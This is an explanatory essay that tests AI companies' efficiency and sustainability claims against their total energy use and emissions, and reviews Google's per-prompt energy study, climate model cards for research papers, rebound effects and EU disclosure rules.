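The companies that run the largest data centres publish yearly environmental reports. These often describe falling energy use per prompt or per unit of computing, while total energy use keeps rising. In June 2026 Harshit Gujral and colleagues proposed five tests for such claims in *Plateau That Never Comes*. They accept that efficiency gains can be real and important, but object when a company or researcher treats a gain in one part of the system as evidence that the whole system is becoming sustainable.

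### Five tests

| Test | Question | Typical failure | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Does the claim concern intensity or totals? | Presenting lower energy per query as sustainability | Total burdens that fall over the same period |
| Boundary | What counts as the system? | Counting the data centre's operation but not hardware, water, materials or local harm | An account of the full system that states what it leaves out |
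| Reinvestment | What happens to the savings? | Using cheaper computing to add features, customers and buildings | Evidence that the savings did not go into more computing |
| Burden shifting | Has the burden fallen or moved? | Moving harm to another stage, place, time or accounting category and calling it a reduction | A fall in the total after counting where the harm went |
| Governance | What ties efficiency to lower total demand? | Promising a future plateau without binding limits | Binding limits on energy, water and materials, and compulsory life-cycle reporting |

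Google reported six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier. That figure does not measure total electricity use, which rose 27% in its data centres from 2023 to 2024. Amazon's cloud division reported designs with up to 46% lower mechanical energy use and concrete with 35% less embodied carbon. Neither figure covers emissions from making its chips, which could be rising even if both figures are right.

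Gujral and colleagues give two different thresholds for greenwashing. In their main text, a claim begins to "function as greenwashing" if it fails all five tests and still presents the system as sustainable, net-zero or levelling off. In the caption to their table of tests, failing on burden shifting and governance is enough. They also write in the main text that a claim that fails on metric, boundary and reinvestment is still an efficiency claim, but in the caption they write this about a claim that passes those three.

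The choice of threshold matters, because they applied the tests to earlier reports from five companies and listed three failures for each:

- Google, Amazon's cloud division and the data-centre operator Equinix failed on metric, boundary and governance.
- Microsoft failed on boundary, burden shifting and governance.
- Meta failed on metric, burden shifting and governance.

No company failed all five tests, so none meets the threshold in the main text, but Microsoft and Meta meet the threshold in the caption. All five companies were expanding, yet none failed the reinvestment test, perhaps because outsiders can seldom tell how a company uses its savings.

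The governance test is too strict for claims about the past. A company that closed some old services and cut its electricity use, water use and emissions by 30%, including those of its suppliers, would fail unless a binding limit had forced the reduction. The test can also be too lenient, since a regulator could set a limit so high that a company passed while it kept growing. It works better for promises, because a company can drop a voluntary target when it becomes inconvenient.

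Gujral and colleagues judge a claim by its effect and say they are not inferring motives. A claim judged this way can still be greenwashing under the European supervisors' definition, which covers unintentional claims, but not under Berrone's. A bigger weakness is that they offer no evidence that the reports reassured readers, which is the effect they describe. They also acknowledge that the companies do not claim their energy use will level off. Their charge is closest to Delmas and Burbano's second definition, which is poor environmental performance combined with positive communication.

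### Google's figure for one prompt

The best-documented efficiency claim from a large AI company is Google's. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that the median text prompt in the Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. Over the previous year, energy use per median prompt had fallen 33-fold and emissions had fallen 44-fold, to 0.03 grams of CO2e.

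Google metered the power supplies of the machines that run Gemini and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours per prompt, and the host machines' processors and memory used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for surges in demand used 0.02, and cooling and other overhead used 0.02.

The account by Elsworth and colleagues is better than the alternatives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt without explaining what it covered. Academic benchmarks usually measure only the chips, and two of them differed sixfold on the energy used by the same open model. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated their result the narrower way, counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, and got 0.10 watt-hours, but they used the higher figure as their main result. Mytton, in *The environmental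 impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, also credits the study with metering a service in production, whereas earlier work relied on theoretical models or small systems.

### What the median hides

Elsworth and colleagues calculated the energy use of the "median prompt" from averages for each model, not from measurements of individual prompts. They ranked the models behind Gemini from lowest to highest by average energy per prompt, then reported the average for the model that handled the prompt halfway along the ranking.

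A modest change in which model answers can therefore move the median a long way. Suppose a small model uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one uses 8. In the first year the small model answers 45% of prompts, so the median is 8. In the second year it answers 55%, so the median is 0.2, a 40-fold fall. The average falls much less:

first year = 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 8 = 4.49 watt-hours

second year = 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 8 = 3.71 watt-hours

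In this example, average energy per prompt has fallen by only 17%, and so has total energy if the number of prompts stays the same. There is no evidence that this happened at Google, but Elsworth and colleagues do not name the models or publish the average, so outsiders can't rule out a smaller version of the same effect. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to "model improvements" and a further 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier. They also mention distillation, in which smaller models such as Gemini Flash learn to imitate larger ones.

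The median was a reasonable choice for describing a typical user's prompt. A few prompts with very long answers, or sent to rarely used models, take far more energy than the rest and pull the average up. Total energy, however, is the average multiplied by the number of prompts, so it includes all the energy these prompts use, even though they barely affect the median.

The starting point was also high. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 watt-hours implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, well above a widely quoted outside estimate of 3 watt-hours for an early version of ChatGPT. Part of the improvement may have come from fixing an unusually inefficient service.

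### From 33-fold to 44-fold

The fall in emissions is larger than the fall in energy mainly because Google used market-based accounting, which credits it for the clean electricity it buys. Its market-based carbon intensity fell from 135 to 94 grams per kWh between 2023 and 2024, while the location-based figure fell only from 366 to 345. With the hardware's embodied and direct emissions of 0.010 grams per prompt, the two methods give:

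market-based = 0.24 × 0.094 + 0.010 ≈ 0.033 grams

location-based = 0.24 × 0.345 + 0.010 ≈ 0.093 grams

By the location-based method, a prompt emits almost three times as much, and emissions per prompt fell about 35-fold over the year. The accounting method therefore affects the emissions per prompt much more than it affects the improvement. Elsworth and colleagues published both carbon intensities, so anyone can check this.

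The study leaves out training, data storage, users' own devices and the networks that carry prompts to Google. It also excludes image and video requests, as Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) pointed out. Google calls the result a "point-in-time analysis" and notes that nobody has independently verified it.

### Google's totals

Google's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, to about 3.5 times its 2019 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its water consumption rose by 34%. Its data centres used 42 TWh of electricity, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026).

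A billion text prompts a day at the median of 0.24 watt-hours each would consume about 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.2% of the data centres' total electricity use. Nearly all the electricity must go to other work, such as more demanding prompts, video, training, search and cloud customers' computing. Total use could therefore rise quickly even if the energy for a typical prompt fell to zero.

Google's total emissions depend heavily on the accounting method. These are the 2025 figures for its parent company, Alphabet, from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, with totals calculated from them:

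| | Market-based (million tonnes CO2e) | Location-based (million tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct emissions | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Purchased energy | 2.8 | 15.1 |
| Supply chain and other indirect emissions | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Total | 18.8 | 31.2 |

Ernst & Young found nothing that needed correcting, but gave only "limited assurance", which involves much less checking than a full examination. The largest supply-chain category, which includes servers and buildings, relies mostly on estimates, and data from suppliers covered only about 7% of it.

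Google measures progress towards its climate target with a lower total. ESG Dive reports that this total leaves out some food and other purchases that Google considers peripheral, and subtracts certificates for suppliers' electricity and for aviation fuel. Supply-chain emissions make up 80% of it, which implies a total of about 14.5 million tonnes. It rose by 18% in 2025, to 81% above its 2019 level. To meet its target of halving emissions from 2019 levels by 2030, Google would have to cut them by 72% in five years.

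In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), Google's chief sustainability officer, Kate Brandt, emphasises a 2% fall in operational emissions and writes that the company's results "prove it's possible to decouple our rapid operational growth from our carbon footprint". Operational emissions are only about a fifth of the footprint Google counts, and the 2% fall depends on market-based accounting. Location-based emissions from purchased energy were 34% higher than the figure Google originally reported for 2024. The footprint grew more slowly than electricity use, which is an achievement, but it still grew. Further down the post, Brandt discloses that supply-chain emissions rose by 25% and that the climate goals are "getting harder" to reach.

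Brandt also says that Google's footprint would have been five times larger without its clean-energy purchases and more efficient hardware and software, which together avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions. If this comparison assumes that Google would have done the same amount of computing without these steps, it ignores the rebound effect. Google probably would not have put AI answers into so many products if each answer had used 33 times as much energy, so some of the "avoided" emissions would never have occurred.

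### Does the prompt study pass the five tests?

- **Metric:** It fails as evidence about totals, because energy per prompt is a measure of intensity and Elsworth and colleagues give no total for Gemini.
- **Boundary:** It does well for answering a text prompt, and it states its exclusions. It is too narrow for the whole product, since it omits training, images and video.
- **Reinvestment:** Nobody outside Google can tell. Its electricity use rose, but without the number of prompts it is impossible to say how much of the saving went into more use of Gemini.
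- **Burden shifting:** It does not pass. Distillation moves some energy use into development, which the study leaves out.
- **Governance:** It fails. Google has a voluntary target for its emissions but no binding limit on its electricity use.

A study can fail several of these tests without being greenwashing. Elsworth and colleagues mostly present the 33-fold reduction for the median prompt as a claim about efficiency. They do not say that Google was using less electricity, which would be false, and they say that the number of users makes further reductions imperative. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint*, which announced the results to the public, likewise gave the reductions per text prompt. The study does go too far when it describes an "important decoupling" of electricity use from emissions, because the evidence is again a market-based figure.

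### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Emissions rose at the other three large companies too. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), Amazon's sustainability report, and Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*:

| Company | Period | Change in emissions from the year before | Climate target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | +25% | Carbon negative by 2030 |
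| Amazon | 2025 | +16% | Net zero by 2040 |
| Meta | 2025 | +45% | Net zero in 2030, now under review |

Part of Microsoft's increase came from stricter accounting. In February 2025 it stopped using renewable energy certificates bought at short notice and separately from the electricity. Its market-based emissions from purchased energy rose from 0.26 to 2.7 million tonnes, while the location-based figure rose by 21%, to 12 million. If the market-based figure had not changed, Microsoft's total would have risen by 10% instead of 25%. Smith and Nakagawa (2026) explain in *Responsibly building the AI future* that the company would rather pay for projects that add new clean power to the grid. Gujral and colleagues failed Microsoft on burden shifting because its previous report showed operational emissions falling while the total rose. That criticism is weaker now that both have risen.

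Microsoft says it matched all its electricity use with renewable energy. It bought or generated 34.5 TWh of the 37 TWh it used, and the claim also counts the renewable share of ordinary grid electricity. The company also replenished more water than it withdrew, but half of its withdrawals were in areas of water stress, and restoring water to one river does not help a town that depends on another. Smith and Nakagawa acknowledge this and say the company will focus more on the places where it withdraws water.

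Amazon's emissions rose to 80.9 million tonnes, but this total includes deliveries and warehouses, and Trellis reports that the company does not publish a separate figure for its cloud division. Emissions per dollar of revenue also rose, from 109.0 to 112.8 grams, so Amazon cannot claim a relative improvement on this measure. Its sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, expects data centres to keep pushing emissions up for years, according to *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026).

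Meta provides the best argument for the governance test. In its *2025 Sustainability Report* (2025), Meta aimed for net-zero emissions across its value chain in 2030 and promised to keep supply-chain emissions at or below their 2021 level by the end of 2031. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that AI then grew faster than Meta had assumed when it made its pledges, and that the company began to consider a later date for net zero. A binding limit would have forced Meta to choose between slower expansion and cleaner supply, but because the target is voluntary, Meta can also change it.

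### Is it greenwashing?

The companies' main defence is that they are buying clean energy on a huge scale but cannot clean up the grid alone. Google signed contracts for 12 gigawatts in 2025, a record for the company. Brandt says that long waits for grid connections, supply delays and regulation are slowing new projects, and that many of Google's suppliers in Asia depend on grids with little clean power. These are good reasons for missing a target, but not for expanding computing faster than clean electricity becomes available. Google could reply that its customers want the services and might otherwise buy them from a company with dirtier electricity.

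Campaigners are more critical. One of them, Sugerman, told Computer Weekly that many claims in Google's 2025 report were "coming up short". That is an opponent's judgement, and Ernst & Young found no material errors when it reviewed the later figures. But its review did not cover whether Google drew fair conclusions from those figures in its publicity.

Le Goff (2025), in *Not greenwashing, but still…*, reviewed the 2025 reports from Google and Microsoft. He found no broken rules and much valuable information, a lot of it independently checked. However, he criticises the companies for "obfuscation-by-complexity": they promote their best figures and leave the less flattering ones in appendices and footnotes, where only experts are likely to find them. The reports also omit emissions from activities that AI makes easier, such as oil exploration, while publicising the emissions that Google's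 products are supposed to prevent.

Le Goff calculated that location-based accounting would have raised Microsoft's 2024 total from 15.5 to 25.2 million tonnes. By Microsoft's figures, it would have raised the total for the year to June 2025 from 21.1 to 30.4 million. He goes too far in calling location-based emissions the "true planetary burden", because they ignore clean power that Microsoft and Google helped to finance. He also says that market-based emissions fell at both companies, but in his table Google's more than tripled between 2020 and 2024, despite a fall in the last year. Microsoft's fell by 43%, not the 56% he gives.

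Microsoft reported that its water consumption fell from almost 8 billion litres in 2023 to almost 6 billion in 2024. Le Goff noticed that the company had changed its method between the two years, and he was right to be suspicious. Microsoft has since applied the new method to earlier years and added volumes it had missed. On the revised figures, consumption rose by 15% between 2023 and 2024, from 5.8 to 6.7 billion litres, and then to 8.2 billion in 2025.

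Whether obfuscation counts as greenwashing depends on the definition. Under Berrone's, it counts only if the company intends to mislead. The European supervisors require sustainability claims to reflect a company's record both "clearly" and "fairly", so a report that makes the less flattering figures hard to find could fail to meet this standard even if every number is correct.

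## What a fuller environmental account contains

To check a green claim, readers need to know at least how long the computing took, how much energy it used and where it took place. NLP researchers have seldom reported all of this. Hershcovich and colleagues read a random sample of 100 papers from the EMNLP conference of 2021 and looked for five kinds of information:

| Information | Share of papers |
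|---|---|
| Training time | 28% |
| Public model weights (the trained parameters) | 13% |
| Location of the computing | 3% |
| Energy used | 0% |
| Emissions | 0% |

These figures are generous because they include borderline cases as reported. None of the 100 papers reported energy use or emissions, so the share across the whole conference was probably below 3%.

They also automatically searched deep-learning papers from ACL's conferences between 2016 and 2022 for relevant phrases. The share with public weights rose from about 1% in 2017 to more than 4% in 2022, and mentions of energy and emissions rose slightly from almost none. The search probably missed many papers, since reading papers by hand found a much higher share with public weights, so it is better evidence of the trend than of the level. Many researchers who gave details such as training time did so to help others reproduce their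 results.

Reporting has probably improved since 2025, when EMNLP began publishing authors' answers about computation. But carbon is still often missing, even from the more recent studies of AI's energy use that Nisar and colleagues reviewed.

### Principles from company accounts

Companies already have rules for reporting emissions, so Hershcovich and colleagues adapted five principles from the GHG Protocol for research:

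- **Relevance:** cover training, testing and deployment, and give readers what they need to make decisions. This includes facts about the model, such as its size, and about its surroundings, such as the electricity supply.
- **Completeness:** report everything relevant. If something is missing, explain why, what data would fill the gap and how you will deal with it in future.
- **Consistency:** use the same methods over time and document any change, so that a new method does not look like a fall in emissions.
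- **Transparency:** give the assumptions, methods and data sources, so that independent researchers can repeat the calculation.
- **Accuracy:** be accurate enough for readers to rely on the result. If in doubt, report the figure anyway and state how confident you are.

The principles can conflict. A laboratory that reports every stage will have to guess at some of them, but if it waits for accurate meter readings it may never publish anything. Hershcovich and colleagues put transparency ahead of accuracy. This is sensible in a field where almost nobody reported energy use, and readers can correct a rough estimate if they can see how the researchers made it.

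They also borrowed the idea of scopes. In company accounts, scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own fuel and equipment, scope 2 covers purchased energy, and scope 3 covers suppliers and customers. The version for research papers uses the same numbers for different things:

| Research scope | What it covers | Closest GHG Protocol scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emissions from the experiments for the paper | 2 |
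| 2 | Other researchers and practitioners using the method to reduce their emissions | 3 |
| 3 | Uses of the technology that reduce emissions or have other benefits | 3 |

The numbering will confuse anyone who knows the GHG Protocol, but a bigger problem is that research scopes 2 and 3 mention only benefits. A team that follows the wording could report that its method helps others save energy and leave out the extra models that people train because training has become cheaper. The GHG Protocol's scope 3, by contrast, counts the emissions that suppliers and customers cause. The research scopes also have no obvious place for emissions from making the hardware, which a company would count under scope 3.

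### The climate performance model card

A model card is a short form that developers publish with a model, originally to describe its purpose, data and limitations. Hershcovich and colleagues propose a version for climate impact, with five basic items and six more for researchers who can provide them:

| | Item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum card | 1. Is the model public? | Yes or no |
| | 2. Training time for the final model | Time |
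| | 3. Time for all experiments | Time |
| | 4. Power of the GPUs and main processors | Watts |
| | 5. Location of the computing | Place |
| Extended card | 6. Carbon intensity of electricity there | g CO2e/kWh |
| | 7. Emissions from training the final model | kg CO2e |
| | 8. Emissions from all experiments | kg CO2e |
| | 9. Average emissions from processing one input | kg CO2e |
| | 10. Expected environmental benefits | Notes |
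| | 11. Comments | Notes |

The first item is there because publishing a model saves other people from having to train it again. Items 7 and 8 use much the same calculation as Strubell and colleagues, but without PUE:

emissions (g) = computing time (hours) × power (kW) × carbon intensity (g/kWh)

Suppose a team trains a model for 50 hours on eight GPUs with a maximum power of 400 watts each, on a grid that emits 300 grams per kWh. The estimated emissions are 50 hours × 3.2 kW × 300 g/kWh = 48,000 grams, or 48 kg.

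The card lets researchers take several shortcuts. They may use the hardware's maximum power from the manufacturer's website, which usually makes the estimate too high. They may also count only the GPUs or only the main processors, whichever do most of the computing, and the formula ignores cooling. Both omissions make the estimate too low. If the GPUs in the example drew 250 watts on average and the data centre's PUE was 1.2, the true figure was 50 × 2.0 × 1.2 × 300 = 36,000 grams, or 36 kg. An error of a third is tolerable for deciding whether a project emitted kilograms or tonnes, but too large for claiming that one method emits 10% less than another.

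The third item is the most useful because failed experiments can use far more energy than the final run. It is also the hardest to fill in, because researchers may disagree about when a project began and what counts as an experiment. Hershcovich and colleagues would accept an estimate with a margin of error.

"Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research" encourages authors to report improvements over alternative solutions, but none of the eleven items on its climate performance model card is for a baseline. The card also has no item for the expected number of queries, changes in accuracy, water use or embodied emissions. Authors can add any of these under "comments", but those with unflattering figures have little reason to.

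### One method, two claims

An invented example shows how much depends on what an author reports. A research team develops a training method that cuts the energy for one run from 320 kWh to 160. To get it working they make 60 runs, while the standard method took 20:

standard method = 20 × 320 = 6,400 kWh

new method = 60 × 160 = 9,600 kWh

The finished model is as accurate as the standard model and uses 0.3 watt-hours per query instead of 0.4. By the break-even rule, it takes 32 million queries to offset the extra 3,200 kWh used in development (3,200,000 watt-hours ÷ 0.1 watt-hours saved per query).

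The team could write:

> Our green training method halves the energy needed to build a language model.

The energy for one run did halve, but the energy for building the model rose by 50%. A more accurate claim would be longer:

> A training run used 160 kWh with our method and 320 kWh with the standard one, at equal accuracy. Our method took 60 runs to develop and the baseline took 20, so development used 9,600 kWh instead of 6,400. The new model saves 0.1 watt-hours per query, so if usage does not change, it will make up the extra 3,200 kWh after 32 million queries. We metered the servers and did not count cooling, water or hardware manufacturing.

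The model card would expose the misleading claim if both models had one. On a grid at 400 grams per kWh, emissions from the final run fall from 128 kg to 64 kg (item 7), while emissions from all experiments rise from 2,560 kg to 3,840 kg (item 8). It could not reveal whether the method saves energy in the end, which depends on how much people use the model:

| Queries | Standard model, total kWh | New model, total kWh |
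|---|---|---|
| 10 million with either model | 10,400 | 12,600 |
| 100 million with either model | 46,400 | 39,600 |
| 100 million with the standard model, 125 million with the new one because it is cheaper | 46,400 | 47,100 |

When a paper comes out, nobody knows how many queries the model will receive, so an honest author can give only the break-even point and the assumptions behind it.

The account may also be too harsh on the inventors. If their paper explains which settings work, another team might need only 20 runs and use 3,200 kWh, half as much as with the standard method. That team's saving alone would offset all the extra energy the inventors used. A developer who expects the method to spread can reasonably say so, as long as they report the forecast separately from the measured result.

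### Effects outside the data centre

The energy for training and queries may be smaller than the effect of what people do with a model. A framework that Kaack and colleagues published in 2022 divides AI's effects on the climate into three levels. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, by Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), extends it to other environmental effects:

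- **Computing:** the resources and pollution involved in training and running models and in making and disposing of hardware.
- **Application:** the immediate effects of a particular use.
- **System:** longer-term changes in behaviour and institutions, including rebound effects.

Suppose a delivery company's vans emit 1,000 tonnes of CO2e a year. Route-planning software cuts the fuel needed per parcel by 10%, and running it emits 1 tonne. At the application level, the software saves 100 tonnes. But deliveries become cheaper and customers order 8% more, so the vans emit 972 tonnes instead of 900. This system-level effect adds 72 tonnes, which leaves a net saving of 27 tonnes after counting the software's own emissions. Reporting only the application-level figure would overstate the saving almost fourfold.

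Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that researchers rarely get as far as the system level. They reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects, of which 58% dealt mainly with applications and only 11% with systemic effects. Fewer than 5% considered water. Overall, 82% of the studies presented AI's effects as positive, but the share varied by level:

| Level | Share of studies with a positive view |
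|---|---|
| Application | 92% |
| Computing | 69% |
| System | 53% |

These percentages describe researchers' conclusions, so they do not show that AI helps the environment in 82% of cases. Researchers often study applications designed to cut energy use, such as smart electricity grids, and seldom study how advertising systems affect consumption. Computing always uses resources, but its figure is still 69% because, as Luna Carmeno and colleagues explain, many of these studies also report efficiency improvements, which made their overall view positive. A relative reduction was therefore often enough for a study to count as positive.

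### Claimed climate benefits

Technology companies often defend AI's energy use by pointing to emissions it could prevent elsewhere. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, collected the most prominent claims of this kind and checked the type of AI and the evidence behind each one. Only 26% cited published academic research, 36% cited no evidence, and the remaining 38% cited some other kind of support, such as a company website.

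Joshi is a clean-energy analyst and advocate, and the title shows which side he is on. His percentages measure how well companies supported their claims, not how much carbon AI saves, since a claim without a citation may still be true. His more damaging finding is that most of the claimed benefits came from "traditional" AI, meaning older, narrower tools such as image classifiers, while the growth in data centres comes mainly from generative AI. He found no example of a consumer chatbot or similar product producing a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions, though companies would have every reason to publicise one.

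Joshi calls the use of one term for both technologies a "bait-and-switch". It resembles TerraChoice's hidden trade-off on a larger scale, because a real benefit from one product makes another look green. A simple test is whether the computing that causes the emissions also prevents them.

AI can also help industries that harm the environment. In *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026) argue that most research looks at either AI's footprint or its benefits, and neglects harmful uses such as oil exploration, deep-sea mining and targeted advertising. They cite an industry analysis which suggests that AI and other digital tools could cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10–20%. If oil sells for $65 a barrel, a 10% saving would make a field that costs $70 a barrel to develop and run profitable, because its cost would fall to $63.

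Kunkel and colleagues do not estimate how much more oil companies would produce as a result, or how much of the saving comes from AI rather than other software. They also cite a finding that the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas in 2022 as in renewable and nuclear energy. That figure covers the whole digital sector, and 2022 was mostly before the boom in generative AI. The evidence shows that a company's account of its climate benefits is incomplete if it leaves out its oil customers, but it doesn't show which effect is larger.

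### Which sectors would use more energy?

A more ambitious estimate comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*. They modelled what would happen to energy use in the United States if businesses adopted AI fully:

| Sector | Change in yearly energy use (TWh) |
|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | −64 |
| Industry | +366 |
| Commercial transport | +328 |
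| Total | +633 |

The figures, converted here from British thermal units, include fuels as well as electricity. The total is about 3.6 times the electricity that US data centres used in 2023. If He and colleagues are right, an account that covers only data centres leaves out most of AI's effect on energy use.

For existing activities, the model works like the delivery example:

change in energy = exposed energy × [(1 − efficiency gain) × (1 + growth in activity) − 1]

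"Exposed energy" means energy used in work that AI could affect. The model adds a further term for entirely new services. For the delivery company, the part in brackets is 0.9 × 1.08 − 1 = −0.028, a fall of 2.8%. Energy use rises if activity grows by more than the efficiency gain divided by one minus that gain. For the vans, this threshold is about 11%.

The results therefore depend on how much extra activity AI is assumed to cause. At the midpoints of He and colleagues' ranges, AI makes the exposed part of industry about 17% more efficient and increases its activity by about 58%, which is above the 20% increase that would cancel the efficiency gain. In commercial buildings, efficiency improves by 15% and activity rises by 12%, which is below the break-even point of 17%.

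Industrial growth of 58% is a very strong assumption. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured rebound from AI in these sectors, so they relied on studies of other technologies. When they ran the model thousands of times with different values, 90% of the totals fell between 152 and 1,207 TWh, but those runs drew on the same assumed ranges. The forecast is too uncertain to plan around. Its most useful point is that the same efficiency gain can lower energy use in an office block, where people need only so much heating, and raise it in freight, where cheaper transport leads people to ship more.

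### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document a model's "known or estimated energy consumption", its training time and the computation used to train it (Annex XI, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu). Developers who do not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computation, but measurements of FLOPs and electricity have shown that such estimates can be far from the real consumption.

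The Green Software Foundation lists several gaps in the law. Developers have to report energy but not carbon, and can leave out embodied emissions. They report to the authorities, not the public, and the law provides no standard method. The foundation benefits from pointing out the lack of a standard method because it promotes its own for measuring AI's footprint, but Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms this gap. Its *Energy and resource efficiency* notes that the Commission has requested technical standards but not yet received them. Codes of conduct on reducing environmental impact are voluntary.

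It is also unclear what the energy consumption "of the model" includes. The legal critique *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) found that the Act did not address the energy used to answer queries, and proposed an interpretation that would include it. By contrast, MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering both training and operation. In the invented example, the developers might report 160 kWh for the final run, 9,600 kWh for all development, or either figure plus the energy for queries. The critique also found that the Act ignores indirect emissions from applications, such as those from extra oil production.

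The voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the EU AI Act may also weaken it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the code exempts companies from reporting energy data they do not have (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission replied that it could only approve or reject the code as a whole. On 19 February 2026 the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). She asked the Commission to explain the energy rules and its view of its own powers (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

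Lagodinsky's objection is strong. The Act already lets a company estimate its energy use from the amount of computation, so a company without a meter reading can still report an estimate. An exemption for missing data would reward companies for not measuring.

### Energy labels

The Commission is also considering an energy and emissions label for AI. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a study that will support the label's design and help determine how to measure energy use in training and inference. Developers had until 15 May 2026 to comment.

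On 21 September 2026 the European Commission put forward a common rating scheme for the energy and water use of data centres (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). The scheme applies to centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing capacity, and the first labels are due in 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026). The ratings run from A to G, like those on European fridges (CircleID, *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*).

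A data-centre label would help a customer choose between two places to run the same model. It could not show whether the model itself was wasteful, because inefficient software can run in an efficient building. A label for models could show this, but a single grade would have to combine very different tasks. A model might earn an A for short answers and a D for long reasoning. Stating the energy per answer and the accuracy for a few standard tasks would be more useful, though harder to fit on a label.

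### Voluntary initiatives

In June 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked large AI companies to go further than European law requires. Under his AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, he wants them to publish the full environmental impact of their systems, including carbon, water and land, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). He also asked them to commit to running all data centres on renewable energy by 2030.

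Renewables supply about 27% of data centres' electricity worldwide and coal about 30%, according to St. John (2026), in *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy*. Unless the initiative sets stricter rules, a company could still claim to meet the 2030 goal by buying certificates to cover its annual electricity use. Publishing hourly data and location-based emissions would make the promise easier to check.

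Governments made a weaker appeal at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* "creates no new obligations", but it encourages signatories to use low-emission electricity, reduce electronic waste, support environmental reporting and pay for AI projects that help the climate. In an annex, governments can tick a box to express interest in asking AI companies for environmental data, "progressively" and voluntarily. Signatories will review their collective progress at each yearly conference until 2030.

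The pledge refers to guidelines that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, issued in 2026 for assessing AI's environmental impact. If governments and companies adopt the same guidelines, their figures will at least be comparable. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, warned at the launch that AI companies' "licence to operate is already on thin ice" in many countries (Sustainability Online, *Framework launched to 'make AI part of the climate solution'*, 2026). Public opposition to data centres may give companies a stronger reason to publish figures than the pledge does.

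### Objections to disclosure

Reporting takes time, and small research groups have less of it to spare. A doctoral student cannot realistically carry out a full life-cycle assessment, and someone who rents computing from a cloud company may not know exactly which machines ran the job. The minimum card avoids most of this problem, since four of its five items are a yes-or-no answer, a location and two durations, and the fifth is on the manufacturer's website. Larger demands make sense only for larger projects, so a conference could ask everyone for the minimum card and require metered energy and a count of all runs only above, say, 10,000 GPU-hours.

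Small groups might also suffer if reviewers used the figures to judge papers. A laboratory with old GPUs on a coal-heavy grid would look worse than a rich one with new GPUs in Sweden, even if both ran the same experiment. Hershcovich and colleagues therefore tell reviewers not to use the card to assess the quality of research, partly because nobody can judge a paper's value until months or years later. Elsewhere they suggest that the field should eventually judge models by how much accuracy they gain from each extra unit of resources. The two proposals are compatible if comparisons of models use the same hardware and grid, and the card is used only to report what a project emitted.

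Rough figures can also look more precise than they are. Strubell and colleagues gave their estimate for an architecture search to six digits, and it turned out to be many times too high. Writing "probably between 30 and 50 kg" instead of "48 kg" would make the uncertainty clearer. Publishing the running time, power and carbon intensity would help more, because other researchers could then find and correct mistakes.

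Disclosure can itself become greenwashing, as Hershcovich and colleagues warned. An author might describe vague future benefits under item 10, choose a weak baseline, or leave out a few failed experiments. Hershcovich and colleagues suggest using a language model to check reports for vague wording, which might catch the first of these problems but not the others. To catch those, someone would have to compare the report with the computer logs. Conferences could do this for a few randomly chosen papers.

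Even honest reporting of emissions may change nothing. Hershcovich and colleagues accept that awareness alone does not change behaviour. A company can publish rising emissions every year and keep expanding. Disclosure helps mainly when customers, regulators or conference organisers act on the figures.

### Caps, taxes and digital sufficiency

A carbon tax makes emitters pay for the harm their emissions cause. A tax of $100 per tonne of CO2 would add 4 cents to each kilowatt-hour on a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh. A chatbot prompt that uses 0.24 watt-hours would cost about a thousandth of a cent more, so hardly anyone would send fewer prompts. The owner of a data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would pay $35 million, or about $9 million on a grid that emits 100 grams per kWh. The tax would therefore affect where companies build and what electricity they buy much more than how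 often people use AI.

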